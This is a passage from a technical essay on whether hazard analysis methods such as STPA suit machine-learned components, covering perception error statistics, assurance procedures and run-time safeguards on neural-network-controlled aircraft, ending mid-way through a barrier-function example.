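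In a talk, Dietterich (2025), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, identifies another gap. He says safety engineering starts by setting an acceptable risk, while machine learning usually starts by pooling as much data as possible, often collected for other purposes. His example of an acceptable risk is one death in 100 million hours for a truck on a motorway. A single truck would have to drive non-stop for more than 11,000 years to cover that many hours. The usual practice does not guarantee that the data cover the conditions in which the truck will operate, or that the trained model meets the safety requirement. Statistical guarantees from learning theory hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

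Engineers have to ask whether a learned component's training data cover its operating conditions, a question that never arose for the A320's rule. Answering it takes evidence about the data as well as about the component's behaviour.

#### The standards claim

None of the steps mentions standards, so the claim that engineers need no new one depends on the other two claims, that the same analysis and the same evidence will do. If both hold, a new standard would have little to add. If the evidence claim fails, the need for a new standard depends on the particular documents, since an existing standard may be loose enough to allow evidence about training data or may offer no useful guidance on it.

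In a 2023 article, Leveson and Thomas call for new ways of certifying all software-intensive systems because, they argue, minor changes to rules written for hardware will not work. They don't ask for a separate regime for AI. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), developers will at first draw on existing risk-management techniques, but machine learning brings a level of uncertainty that requires new approaches.

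## The view that the analysis must reach into training and the model

STPA's prompts gave the analysts of the invented car no way to find out why the detector missed the woman in the dark coat. Some researchers keep the method but argue that its search for causal scenarios has to include how people collected the data, trained the network and tested it, because the cause of a network's misbehavior often lies there. A few would also search the network itself.

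This idea was unusual among STPA users when Qi and colleagues surveyed their work in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They kept 31 of the 144 papers they found, and by their table only two of those modelled the development process as well as the system in operation. An analysis that covers only the car in operation can record that its detector misses people at dusk, but its diagram leaves out the decision about which images to train the detector on.

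### Control loops for training, and for layers

Qi and colleagues proposed a remedy, DeepSTPA, and tried it on an emergency braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The analyst begins as usual, with a control structure in which the learned controller commands the brakes. The analyst then adds control loops for data work, training and evaluation, and looks for unsafe control actions in those loops too.

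One of their examples is an incomplete reward function. The reward function is the formula that scores the policy during training. Suppose developers trained the invented car's brake with a reward that took off points for hitting pedestrians but none for braking hard in front of a van. Training would favour a policy that brakes for every shadow, because it loses no points for braking, and the car would constantly cause the second hazard. The matching constraint is that the reward must cover every hazard on the analysts' list. Unlike the network's weights, a reward function is short enough for a reviewer to read and compare with the list.

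This part of DeepSTPA fits STAMP easily, because a developer who adjusts the training and receives test results is a controller with feedback and a process model. Like any controller's process model, hers can be wrong. For example, she may believe that the training images include plenty of people at dusk when they include few.

DeepSTPA next models what happens in the layers of a neural network, each of which works on the output of the one before, so that the analyst can trace a wrong command to its origin. Here Qi and colleagues count a kernel size as an unsafe control action. A kernel is a small window, perhaps three pixels by three, that a layer slides across an image to detect patterns. The developer fixes its size before training.

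Treating kernel size as a command stretches the concept a long way. A command is unsafe because of its context, but the kernel size is the same whenever the car drives, and it can't come too late or stop too soon. The developer's choice of size could count as the command, but the training loop already covers her choices. The analyst also gets no usable constraint, because no calculation like the one behind the 16.2 m limit shows that a network with small kernels will miss a woman in a long coat and one with larger kernels will find her. Developers would have to train both networks and count the misses.

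There is little evidence that the added detail helps. Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with plain STPA, but they designed DeepSTPA themselves, and the comparison is their own qualitative rating. The detail may also mislead. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an article on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, that the more detailed a STAMP model is, the more likely people are to assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

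### Replacing the diagram with experiments

*RL-STPA* addresses a different problem. STPA requires the analyst to list a controller's commands and the contexts in which it gives them. No such list exists for a learned policy that turns measurements straight into motor commands, and checking every possible state and action is computationally infeasible. The researchers therefore drop the control structure and divide the mission into phases. They train the policy on the whole mission, then test it on one phase at a time while varying the conditions.

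Their case is a simulated drone that delivers a parcel in a forest. It must take off and navigate, avoid trees, and land, always staying at least 0.25 m from any obstacle. They report results for the tree-avoidance phase. The drone got past the obstacle on every flight in still air and on 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 m/s, but on only 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded on 90% of flights.

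The researchers' own analysis does not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles of the size it trained on. The first hazard on their list is coming too close to an obstacle, and the drone did that even in still air with a single tree. They counted those flights as successes because it didn't crash. They also ran only 20 flights in still air, and a drone that crashed on one flight in eight would still have about a 7% chance of completing 20 without a crash.

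The STPA steps did supply the distance-to-obstacle measure, which exposed the problem that a plain success rate would have hidden, but any team that tested the drone in wind would have seen the rest.

Much of the original method is missing. The "control action" in the researchers' table is "obstacle avoidance", which describes a stretch of behaviour, not a command from the policy. They also set out to estimate how likely each loss scenario is, whereas Leveson and Thomas designed STPA as a worst-case method. Finally, the researchers search for correlations instead of causes. They can tell that the drone steers too little or too much in wind, but they admit that they can't fully explain why the network does so and that their tests may miss rare cases.

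They used their findings to train the drone further, adding 3 million steps at each wind level to the original 20 million and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The remedy is sensible, but they leave the results to future work, so we don't yet know whether it made the drone safer.

### The people who build the model

Other researchers extend the analysis to development but not to the inside of the model. In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon examined three real uses of AI. A Dutch project uses linear regression, a simple statistical technique, to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. A Canadian project uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for an artificial pancreas. In the third case, artists make storyboards with text-to-image programs.

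Rismani followed Leveson and Thomas's handbook for each case and checked the results against the literature and with experts. For the image generators she also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. She drew three system boundaries per case, covering different stages of development and use. She then drew a control diagram for each of the nine boundaries.

In the diagram for the sepsis data, every controller is a person or a team, and they control the data set. One unsafe control action is that the data team selects clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, although the alarm is supposed to come before anyone suspects it. A model trained on such variables could score well in tests and still alert doctors on the ward only to cases they already suspected. An analyst who drew only the ward, with its doctors, babies and alarms, would probably not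 find this mistake. In another scenario, which is organisational, developers of image generators often use data that a different group assembled earlier for its own purposes, and they have no channel for telling that group what is wrong with it.

The PHASE study concludes that the concepts and steps of STPA readily apply to AI systems with a few adaptations, which it collects in a guideline. The main one was widening the list of losses to include things like privacy, creativity and a doctor's reputation. The study also concedes that developers choose a model's architecture and data but do not control what it learns, which limits how far an analyst can draw a system boundary around the model itself. This counts against DeepSTPA's layer-level control structure, which is of little use if nobody controls what the layers learn.

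Moving the boundary also changes what counts as a hazard. One hazard in the sepsis case is that the system produces a model that does not meet its performance requirements. This is a bad state of the development team's own system, but for the hospital it is one possible cause of a missed diagnosis, and Leveson and Thomas exclude such causes from the list of hazards. An analyst who treats a poor accuracy score as the hazard is again asking whether a component meets its specification.

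Four graduate students tried a draft of the guideline, and their comments helped make it clearer. The trial was too small to show whether PHASE finds more than another method would, and the main evidence remains three analyses by the people who wrote the guideline.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, move the analysis away from the model altogether. The paper treats models in the same way as the Carnegie Mellon course, which Kästner co-wrote. Its example is a customised version of ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. The researchers assume the language model will sometimes ignore instructions or invent facts, and ask what to build around it.

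They count a much wider range of people as stakeholders than STPA usually does, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. With help from a language model, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They then collected 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard and worked out designs for three of them.

The most convincing result concerns a dashboard for monitoring the product. When the researchers analysed their own design, they noticed that nothing ensured an operator would look at the dashboard, or would keep looking after a run of false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for finding and eliminating false alerts, and a monthly check with the operator. They found the flaw without any knowledge of the language model's internals, as a defender of the conventional view would expect.

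The list of hazards is less convincing. One entry is that the system has no central dashboard, which is a missing remedy, and counting missing remedies as hazards makes the list very long. Another is that the system recommends trails in hazardous conditions, which could kill a hiker, but this hazard is not among the three that the researchers worked out. They understandably chose those three to show that the method covers more than physical harm, but the choice also shows how a serious hazard can get lost among 50. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable. The language model examined all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but developers still have to judge which of its suggestions matter.

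*SAMD* (2026) is a tool for finding ways that false data could reach medical devices with learned components. It draws on STPA-Sec, a variant of STPA that adds deliberate attacks to the possible causes of a hazard. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA to the oversight of algorithms used by public bodies. The researchers found the full method too complex for participants, so they asked participants only to map the control structure and did the remaining steps themselves. DeepSTPA tries to look inside the model, whereas these researchers treat the opacity of a decision-making algorithm as a hazard in its own right, which the system has to prevent.

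### York's supplements to existing practice

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) at the University of York reach a related position without starting from STPA. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, they write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement those processes, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. They describe an autonomous machine as cycling through sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensing and understanding produce a world model, which is close to what Leveson calls a process model.

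York has a separate analysis for each half of the cycle. SAUS covers the ways sensors and learned perception could put errors into the world model that lead to a hazardous decision. SADA covers decisions that would be bad even if the world model were perfect. In the invented car, the detector's failure to report the woman falls under SAUS, while a controller braking hard when its world model shows a van close behind falls under SADA.

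Two larger procedures surround these. SACE covers the whole machine in eight phases, beginning with the conditions in which it is meant to work. One phase deals with what it should do when it leaves those conditions, which McDermid and colleagues think it is unrealistic to rule out. AMLAS, the procedure behind the 34 pieces of evidence for the simulated braking system SMIRK, covers the learned component in six:

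1. define the component's role in the system;
2. derive its performance and robustness requirements;
3. show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced;
4. show that the trained model meets the requirements;
5. test it on realistic but difficult data that its developers did not use;
6. show that the results still hold on the machine's own hardware.

The third phase prompts the analysts of the hypothetical car to ask a new question, how many people in dark coats at dusk appear in the training images, but they still have to think of dark coats themselves.

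Both procedures end in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. McDermid and colleagues admit that the approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. SMIRK's developers, who did not help design AMLAS, could therefore follow every phase and still have to decide for themselves when to stop testing. York's engineers also have more experience with AMLAS than with SACE, and have used AMLAS on a satellite that detects wildfires.

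Leveson would object to parts of this. One phase of SACE works upward from component failures, may include FMEA, and treats a missed object as one of the failures to be managed. York's approach supplements established safety engineering as a whole, including methods she wants to replace.

### What the extensions concede

The extensions support the conventional view on where an analysis should begin. *RL-STPA* leaves the first step of STPA unchanged, and *From Silos to Systems* reports little difficulty applying it. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that AI is so different that safety has to be reinvented. In the disasters they study, people usually knew about the dangers and did not act on them, a problem that a new method would not have solved. But they leave open whether STAMP's tools have to change for systems that developers specify through examples instead of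 step-by-step instructions.

The claim that engineers need no new kind of evidence is harder to defend. AMLAS requires evidence about data and training, and the analysis in *RL-STPA* can't be completed without experiments on the trained policy. Records of training data are also much less reassuring than records of a weld. A defender of the conventional view could point out that engineers have always wanted to know how a part was made, as when the buyer of a pressure tank asks for welding records as well as a pressure test. But a welding inspector knows which flaws weaken a tank and can look for them, while nobody has a comparable list for a set of training images.

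The extensions also partly support the case for a separate safety discipline for perception. Looking beyond the operating car revealed useful causes, such as a careless reward function, but to explain why a network misses a particular person, researchers end up counting errors under chosen conditions. None of the added control loops establishes how many misses are tolerable. SAUS is already a specialised safety analysis of perception, adapted to the errors that learned models make.

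York does not concede that the analysis needs a separate starting point. McDermid and colleagues derive the requirements for perception from the safety requirements of the whole machine, as the analysts of the invented car did.

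## The view that perception errors need their own safety engineering

York's engineers analyze the safety of perception separately but derive its requirements from those of the whole machine. Other engineers focus on the next step, which is showing that a detector is safe even though it gets some fraction of images wrong. Their work can be read as criticizing STPA on three grounds: STPA does not find perception errors, identify which of them matter most, or provide evidence that a detector is good enough.

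Most of this work is not about STPA. The exception is Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), who tried STPA on a driverless car in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* and criticise it by name. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, criticise the safety cases that developers write for automated driving, so applying their argument to STPA is an inference. Applying the argument of Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report they revised in 2025, is also an inference. They mention STPA with approval as a way to find accidents caused by interactions between working parts. They then turn to failures of the AI components themselves, because they consider current AI unreliable enough to be "a significant source of component failure". Their definition of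 failure includes departures from what people implicitly expect, so a missed pedestrian counts as a failure however the requirement is worded.

### Does STPA find perception errors?

ISO 21448 is the car industry's standard for dangers that arise even when no hardware or software is faulty. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off dangerous behaviour, and it suggests STPA as one way of finding them. Graubohm and colleagues tested that suggestion on a single hazard, almost the same as H-1 for the invented car, in which the car comes closer to a pedestrian than an adequate minimum distance. They derived 12 unsafe control actions and 103 causal scenarios from it. They set 48 scenarios aside, mainly because these concerned faults in control units or communication networks, and linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some of these conditions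 were each linked to more than 40 scenarios.

Their main objection is that STPA does little to identify hazards, because analysts must list them before they start. In a field as new as automated driving, nobody can assume that the list is complete. They also found that analysts who overlook one form of dangerous behaviour, such as swerving towards a pedestrian at the roadside, will miss every unsafe control action that could cause it. Finally, they consider the handbook's fourth step too vague to produce a list of triggering conditions, so they added a fifth step to do this.

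The objection about hazards is fair, but it has little to do with perception. In STPA, a missed pedestrian is a cause of a hazard. The fourth step covers wrong process models and inadequate feedback, so an analyst who works through its prompts will almost certainly consider what happens when the detector is wrong.

Graubohm and colleagues' example supports this reply. A car reacts too late to a person in its path. The analysts trace the late reaction to wrong information from the perception system, then record low sun as a possible trigger because it can dazzle sensors that are not robust enough. They also reject other researchers' harsher criticism that the lack of guidance reduces STPA to random brainstorming. In their experience, the search is systematic because it starts from a specific dangerous command.

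Others have also found STPA useful for learned perception. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes an STPA-based approach that derives requirements for learned perception components and links them to measurable properties like performance. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an application of STPA to a face recognition system used in criminal justice, which found previously unrecognised hazards.

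The charge is therefore wrong as a general statement, but it is right about the last step, from "wrong information from the perception system" to the particular people the detector will miss. Low sun is easy to think of because it also troubles human drivers, but a network can go wrong for reasons that no driver shares. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. No control diagram would prompt an analyst to ask about the snow. Salay and colleagues suggest a specialised method, CV-HAZOP, in which analysts model the computer vision process and use guide words to ask how something could disturb each part of it. That should produce a longer list of conditions than the handbook's prompts, but it may still miss cases like the snow, which disturbed nothing and was a bad reason for a usually correct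 answer.

### Which errors matter most?

Detectors often make mistakes, and most of them are harmless. As Salay and colleagues point out, missing a vehicle close to the car may be dangerous, while missing one far away may not matter. Developers who can afford only a limited number of new images need to know which errors to work on, and they cannot tell from the 55 scenarios in the German study whether to start with low sun or rain.

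The National Academies define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they treat estimating both for every potential harm as central to safety engineering. STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. The two positions are hard to reconcile, although the National Academies committee does not present its position as a criticism of STPA and cites Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* in the same chapter.

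A recent attempt at ranking comes from Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, who say that nobody had studied these risks systematically for perception in automated driving. They use HARA, the car industry's established risk assessment, which rates a hazard by its severity, by how often the car is exposed to the situation and by whether the driver can still control it. They apply it to five weaknesses of neural networks:

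- poor performance in unfamiliar conditions;
- heavy demand for computing power, which can delay a response;
- opacity;
- implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input, including changes that an attacker makes deliberately.

Failing to detect an object in unfamiliar conditions receives the highest severity rating because it can kill. Implausible outputs are rated as more controllable because a driver may be able to recover from a sudden manoeuvre.

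These ratings are the researchers' judgements and do not come from measured error rates. The categories are also too broad to guide much work on a detector. "Unfamiliar conditions" covers the woman in the long coat, the wheelchair user at night and everything else the developers left out of their images. The table of hazards includes opacity, although the researchers concede that it is not directly hazardous. An STPA analyst would list opacity, if at all, among the reasons why causes go unnoticed.

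One defence of STPA is that numerical risk estimates are sometimes worse than none. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate method for the risks of the most advanced AI models, because data are sparse and calculation breaks down for unprecedented events. This is reasonable for events that have never happened, but less convincing for a pedestrian detector, because developers can count its misses.

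Leveson and Thomas objected to probabilities on the grounds that software errors are not random. A trained detector's errors aren't random either, but the conditions that cause them occur at some rate. Some proportion of the people who cross the road at dusk wear long dark coats, and if the detector always misses them, that proportion is the probability of a miss from that cause. But nobody knows the proportion for conditions they have not thought of.

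### Seventeen images of one pedestrian

Suppose the invented car's detector can pick out a person from 40 m away. The car must start braking at 16.2 m, which leaves 23.8 m in which to detect her. At 50 km/h the car covers that distance in 1.7 s, so at ten images a second the detector has 17 chances to detect her.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing her in all 17 images is 0.1¹⁷, or 10⁻¹⁷. A detector that encountered a new pedestrian every second would fail this way about once in three billion years.

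That figure assumes the controller brakes on a single report. Under the programmers' original rule, the car fails unless the detector reports the pedestrian in three consecutive images out of the 17. With the same detector and the same independent misses, the probability of failure is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or seven pedestrians in 100,000. The confirmation rule alone raises the risk by a factor of several trillion, which clearly illustrates Leveson's point that a component's score is a poor guide to safety.

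But the misses are not independent, because the woman wears the same coat in all 17 images. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is of a kind that the detector never recognises, while it misses the others in 10% of images as before. Going back to the controller that brakes on one report, the probability of missing a pedestrian altogether is

0.999 × 10⁻¹⁷ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 10⁻³.

This is a hundred trillion times the first estimate. If a car meets one pedestrian in its path each day, it will fail to brake about once every three years, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars will fail to brake about once a day.

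The detector's usual score, its average miss rate per image, rises only from 10% to 10.09%. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen pedestrians has a 37% chance of including nobody of the unrecognisable kind, and if it does include one, her misses will look like ordinary misses. Developers could improve the average considerably by working on the other 999 in every 1,000 pedestrians without reducing the danger.

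### A link between the detector and the crash

Salay and colleagues provide a general method for calculations like this one. They had noticed that safety arguments about whole vehicles were not connected to arguments about components. One safety case template, for example, includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a component correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them, but it does not explain how the component's accuracy affects the crash rate. They also describe an earlier safety case for learned components, by Burton and colleagues, as high-level.

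Their own template starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle, as STPA does. For each dangerous driving scenario, the analysts work out which sequences of perception errors would cause a crash. The risk from such a sequence is the product of three probabilities: that the scenario occurs, that the sequence occurs during it, and that a crash follows. The analysts then split the probability of the sequence by the conditions that affect perception, such as weather, light or the surface of an object:

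P(sequence) = Σ P(sequence | condition) × P(condition).

Salay and colleagues give the example of a car waiting to turn left that misjudges an oncoming vehicle's speed because it repeatedly gets the vehicle's position wrong. If rain causes the errors, they treat each error as independent. If the oncoming vehicle's reflective surface causes them, the errors persist from image to image, and the analysts need a different formula.

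The result is a set of error rates that count only dangerous errors, each measured under its own conditions. That answers the complaint about ranking, because developers can see which condition contributes most to the total risk. But it works only for conditions that somebody has listed. Everything else goes into a "nominal" category. If nobody had thought of the woman in the coat, she would be counted there, along with all the pedestrians whom the detector handles well.

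Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to each measured error rate, but the approximation they use is least accurate at the very low rates that safety requires. For 99% confidence, the margin is 2.58 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*), where *m* is the measured error rate and *N* the number of images. If a detector makes no errors in 1,000 images, both *m* and the margin are zero, so the calculated risk is zero. Yet a detector that misses 0.3% of the time would also make no errors in about one of every 20 such tests.

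A second detector may catch objects that the first misses, but the two may also miss the same objects. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, both will fail on the same demand once in 100 million, provided that their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate this independence and no strong reason to assume it, since some scenes are hard to interpret and may cause every component to fail at once.

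Perception errors are a problem for software that checks a car's planned actions for safety. If the software relies on the same picture of the surroundings as the planner, neither will account for a pedestrian missing from that picture. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that traditional safety monitors often assume perception is reliable.

### Why "pedestrian" resists specification

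The requirement for the invented detector specifies the 16.2 m exactly but leaves "pedestrian" vague. The word may or may not cover a man on a skateboard, a child in a carrier on her father's back or someone half out of a parked car. People would settle nearly all such cases at a glance, but the detector receives a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and nobody can write down which grids contain a pedestrian. By contrast, the designers of the Airbus A320 could state their 72-knot rule for the spoilers exactly.

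The National Academies ask the same question about a car in an image and find no clear way to answer it. According to Salay and colleagues, developers prefer machine learning for perception because the tasks are hard to specify. If someone could write the specification, a programmer could probably implement it, and there would be less need for a network. Engineers can still specify parts of the task. For example, one study that Salay and colleagues cite derived a requirement that a detector place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. This requirement is useful, but it assumes that someone has already defined what counts as a pedestrian.

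In practice, the training examples take the place of a specification. The National Academies point out that these examples are always incomplete, because nobody can collect an image for every situation. Developers have to assume that the network behaves smoothly in the gaps, so that an input between two examples gets an answer between their labels.

In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) proposes a way to check this assumption. Developers move in small steps from one training example to a neighbouring one. At each step, they compare the network's output with the value on a straight line between its outputs for the two examples. If the largest gap is big, they collect another example at that point and retrain.

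Dietterich acknowledges that the proposal cannot be applied to images pixel by pixel, because the midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure that no camera would record. The steps between examples have to run through descriptions of the scene, such as a pedestrian's position and speed. He also warns that the available methods may not scale up. The check covers only the space between examples, so if everyone in the training images wears a short jacket, it does not cover a person in a long coat.

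Dietterich says that engineers without a specification can still recognise bad behaviour and search for it. He reports such a search on a system that detects runways. Of the cases the search algorithm selected, 57.2% fell in regions where the system failed, compared with 0.6% of cases drawn at random. After correcting for the deliberate selection of difficult cases, the estimated probability of failure was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170. This is much better evidence than an average score, because it shows where the failures are as well as how common they are. The search depends on a simulator and on a model of how often each situation occurs, so it will not find a coat that is not in the simulator. *RL-STPA* has the same limitation, since its analysis assumes that the simulation is faithful.

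### Tests without an understanding of the design

Developers cannot show that conventional software is safe by testing alone either. This is the usual reply to complaints about learned components, but Bloomfield and Rushby explain why it is weaker than it seems. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failure. To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, as aircraft must, engineers would have to test it for around 115,000 years.

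Aircraft manufacturers avoid this because they have also examined the design. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the software contains no faults, *n* hours of failure-free testing justify expecting about 10*n* more. So 10,000 hours of tests can support the 100,000 hours that a new type might fly in its first year, and experience from that year then supports the next.

The factor of ten depends on understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. They report that Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, rejects this step-by-step extension when it rests on tests and experience alone, but accepts it when engineers have justified confidence beforehand. His objection, which wasn't to STPA, also applies to treating a detector as ordinary software, because the detector's developers have tests and experience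 but lack that prior confidence.

A defender of STPA can fairly reply that STPA was never meant to provide evidence about components. But they cannot then also claim that engineers need no new kind of evidence, because conventional evidence depends on studying the design as well as on testing.

### What the National Academies recommend

The 2025 National Academies study accepts that learned perception will never be perfect and examines how engineers should build systems around it. It concludes that today's learned components are not good enough for safety-critical use, because their statistical methods give too little weight to unusual situations. Part of its evidence is that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on an established benchmark that tests image classifiers against maliciously altered images.

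The committee's main remedy is to assess performance by scenario instead of relying on an average. Developers would divide the system's operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and specify how much training data the component needs for each and how that data must vary. They would also set an accuracy target for each scenario, with lower error rates where mistakes could do more harm. A separate team would collect its own data to test the result. If the catalogue includes "pedestrian in dark clothing at dusk", a failure to detect the woman in the coat would show up in that scenario's results instead of being hidden in an overall score of 10.09%.

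For people and objects that are not in the catalogue, the committee wants each learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. It acknowledges that these detectors can miss things, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, and something new may look familiar if it differs in a way that the training data never varied. Developers also can't keep a collection of truly unexpected examples for testing, because once they have such examples they will want to train on them. They can hold back some known kinds of object from training and test whether the detector notices these, but this assumes that the objects resemble future surprises, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

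Several of the recommendations concern the whole vehicle. If the camera cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the committee wants the car to slow down and move closer until it can. This requires the detector to report its confidence accurately, so that reports made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. In STPA's terms, the braking controller's process model would hold a probability that the path is clear instead of a simple yes or no. STPA allows this, though the handbook's examples mostly involve states that a controller has either right or wrong.

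The committee also wants an "outer loop" in which developers collect data on new kinds of object after the system enters service, retrain the network and adjust the vehicle's behaviour. Dietterich describes similar work in the second part of his talk, where he cites Leveson, adopts her view of safety as a control problem, and counts the team that updates the system and government regulators among the controllers. The first part covers where to collect training examples and how to estimate a detector's failure rate, which Leveson's method leaves to others.

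## Whether safeguards can contain a learned component: two neural-network aircraft

Developers could avoid many of the hard questions about unlisted conditions and repeated misses if a safeguard prevented the hazard whatever the learned component did. Aircraft are well suited to trying this because test crews can fly them in controlled airspace, with spare altitude and a pilot ready to take over, and the instruments already measure most of what a safeguard needs.

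### A network that might do anything

On 25 July 2023, machine-learned agents flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, on a three-hour sortie over the test range at Eglin in Florida. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, this was the first flight of the laboratory's machine-learned algorithms on that aircraft. The agents, which had trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, took in the aircraft's state, its safety limits and information about other objects. They produced commands for how hard to pull (in multiples of gravity, g), how fast to roll and how much throttle to use.

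Bowers and Thomas, in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe the STPA that preceded the flight. Ryan Bowers belongs to the 40th Flight Test Squadron, which tests AI-enabled aircraft, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The agents' decisions were hard to explain, their experience came from simulation, and separate programmes had developed the agents and the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas therefore made about the strictest assumption possible, treating the AI as a black box that "could do anything at any time", and asked whether the safeguards around it could handle every situation.

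The team held three sessions. It spent four days on training and on the aircraft alone, five days on the aircraft with the AI, and two more days on the same combination with more detail about the AI. It concentrated on how the crew would run the flight test and left the internal design of the systems aside. The safeguards came in three layers:

- **The aircraft.** An auto-disable function switched the agent off if speed or altitude went outside set limits. Command limiters clipped each of the agent's commands to a minimum and a maximum.
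- **The agent.** Its developers had trained it to stay within the limits, and it switched itself off if it exceeded them.
- **The test procedures.** A remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if it broke any limit. The crew also received a briefing on unsafe things the agent might do.

An analyst who assumes that the agent might do anything can't count its training as protection. The agent's ability to switch itself off counts only if the shutoff works independently of the network. Most of the protection must therefore come from the aircraft and the crew.

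### Flaws in the safeguards

STPA revealed problems in both. The command limiters checked each command separately and at each instant. An agent could pull up as hard as the limiter allowed while closing the throttle, and lose speed quickly without exceeding either limit. Bowers and Thomas also point out that the limiters ignored earlier commands, so they would not stop an agent from rolling the aircraft left and right in ever larger swings. They recommended a mechanism that prevents unsafe manoeuvres, which is much harder to build than a limiter because it has to predict where the aircraft is going.

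The auto-disable function had a different weakness. The team could not easily change its altitude and airspeed bounds, so they could test it only by flying the aircraft to the real limits. With adjustable bounds, the crew could have set an artificial floor at a comfortable height and checked that the agent switched off there. Bowers and Thomas recommended adjustable bounds and wanted testers involved early in the design.

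The remote pilot, who was supposed to step in if the other safeguards failed, had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control, so a pilot could leave the aircraft to an agent that was not flying it. The supervisor of the invented car had a similar problem with his dashboard light.

The analysts would have found the same flaws if a conventional autopilot, rather than a neural network, had sent the commands, which supports the claim that the same hazard analysis applies to both. Bowers and Thomas judged the safeguards "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's own mechanisms would not have prevented every likely problem, and extra test procedures could make up for that only in a heavy-handed way. The design was already fixed, so some of the remedies were improvised. They concluded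 that STPA had been effective at finding new hazards, though it need not be the only method. However, Thomas teaches STPA, and they did not compare it with another method.

The flight is weaker evidence that the safeguards can contain the agent than it may seem. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reports that the algorithms had already been through millions of hours of simulation, ten sorties on another test aircraft, tests with the Valkyrie's hardware and ground tests. The Air Force did not rely on the safeguards alone, and an agent that behaves well rarely triggers them.

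### A filter that looks ahead

Clipping is a poor safeguard because whether a command is safe depends on the state of the aircraft. A better safeguard would compare the command with that state. In run-time assurance, which is based on this idea, a separate safeguard monitors the controller and overrides it when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a safeguard planned for a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". A neural network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A filter between the network and the wingman's controls would keep the wingman at a safe distance from the lead and inside the approved airspace. The wingman would also carry a safety pilot and an older safeguard, the envelope protection monitor,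 which hands control to the pilot when quantities such as speed or the angle of the wings to the airflow go out of range.

At each step the network proposes a command, *u*_des. The filter sends the permitted command that is closest to it:

minimise ‖*u*_des − *u*‖² over all *u*, subject to BC(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0,

where *x* is the state of the aircraft and BC is the barrier condition. If the network's own command satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged.

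The condition uses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive in safe states, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The current distance between the aircraft is not enough to define *h*. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum permitted distance but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. So *h* may be positive only in states from which some available command can keep the aircraft safe from then on. The barrier condition then limits how fast *h* may fall:

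BC(*x*, *u*) = d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, α(*h*) is large and the network can do almost anything, but α(*h*) shrinks to zero at the edge. There *h* may not fall any further, so an aircraft that starts in a safe state stays in one.

### The distance to a fence

Suppose a drone is flying straight at the boundary of its permitted airspace, a fence that exists only as coordinates. It is going at 50 m/s and can slow down at 5 m/s². It needs 50² / (2 × 5) = 250 m to stop. If *d* is the distance to the fence and *v* the speed, a suitable function is

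*h* = *d* − *v*²/10.

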